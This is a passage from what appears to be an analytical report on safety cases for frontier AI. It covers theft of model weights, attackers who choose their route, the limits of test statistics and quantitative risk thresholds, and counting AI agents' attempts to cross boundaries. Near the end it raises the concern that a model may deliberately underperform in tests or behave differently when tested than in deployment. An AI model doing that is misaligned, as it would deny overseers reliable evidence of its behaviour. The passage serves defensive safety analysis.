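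The critics are probably right about cut-set arguments, because many of the best cuts are design decisions, such as how many copies of the weights exist, how many connections leave the data centre and which AI agents can read the weights. These decisions are much easier to make before the developer builds the data centre than afterwards. Deleting an old copy of the weights also removes a route entirely, whereas guarding the copy leaves some risk. The developer should therefore start the graph at the design stage and record the routes it eliminated as well as those it guards.

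The critics' tradition helps less with deliberate attacks. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, with significant differences. A safety case covering weight theft has to draw on both, as vital area identification does at nuclear plants.

### Probabilities and attackers who choose their route

The one-in-a-thousand limit assumes that the probabilities are meaningful. Unlike a failing pump, a thief can study a plant's defences and choose where to attack. Suppose each figure in the weights example is the chance that an attacker succeeds if they try that route, and that the attacker knows about the unlisted route.

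| Defences | Credential route (a, b, e) | Server route (c, e) | Unlisted route | Attacker's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| c ten times rarer | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| e ten times rarer | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Making c ten times rarer reduces the attacker's best chance by a factor of only 2.5, because the attacker switches to the credential route. Making e ten times rarer reduces it by a factor of five. Making e even rarer would not reduce it further, because the attacker has already switched to the unlisted route.

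Test results have a similar weakness, and the calculation with 300 clean tests holds only for random attacks. If a control stops 990 of 1,000 test attacks but the other ten all use the same trick, an attacker who knows the trick will succeed almost every time. After any successful test attack, the developer should treat the control as broken, repair it and restart the count of clean tests.

Some researchers therefore avoid numbers. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative risk threshold because nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably for frontier AI, and they worry that numbers would suggest more rigour than the methods have. Carlucci and colleagues find that every stage of the calculation fails for loss of control. Researchers have no agreed way to divide loss of control into steps, there have been no catastrophic cases from which to calculate a rate, and tests of whether a model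 would attempt it are immature. Conventional cyber attacks are easier to quantify because analysts have a standard list of attack steps and decades of records.

Bloomfield and Rushby defend the careful use of numbers as statements of belief. Both vague words and precise numbers can mislead. Officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, and this contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, managers relied on risk figures that were far too optimistic, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

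A single yearly probability combines how often capable attackers will try with how likely an attacker of a stated ability is to succeed on the best available route. A reasonable compromise is to estimate the two separately. The frequency of attempts is mostly guesswork, and the developer should label it as such. Red teams can at least partly test the chance of success. The coverage claim needs no probabilities, so it still holds if both estimates are wrong.

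AI agents are a partial exception. A developer can run the same model thousands of times on realistic tasks and count how often it tries to cross a boundary, which is closer to measuring how often a pump fails than to predicting what a thief will do. The count is informative only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues note that DeepMind's case offers no proof that the model did not deliberately underperform in tests, and a developer relying on such counts would have to answer the same objection.
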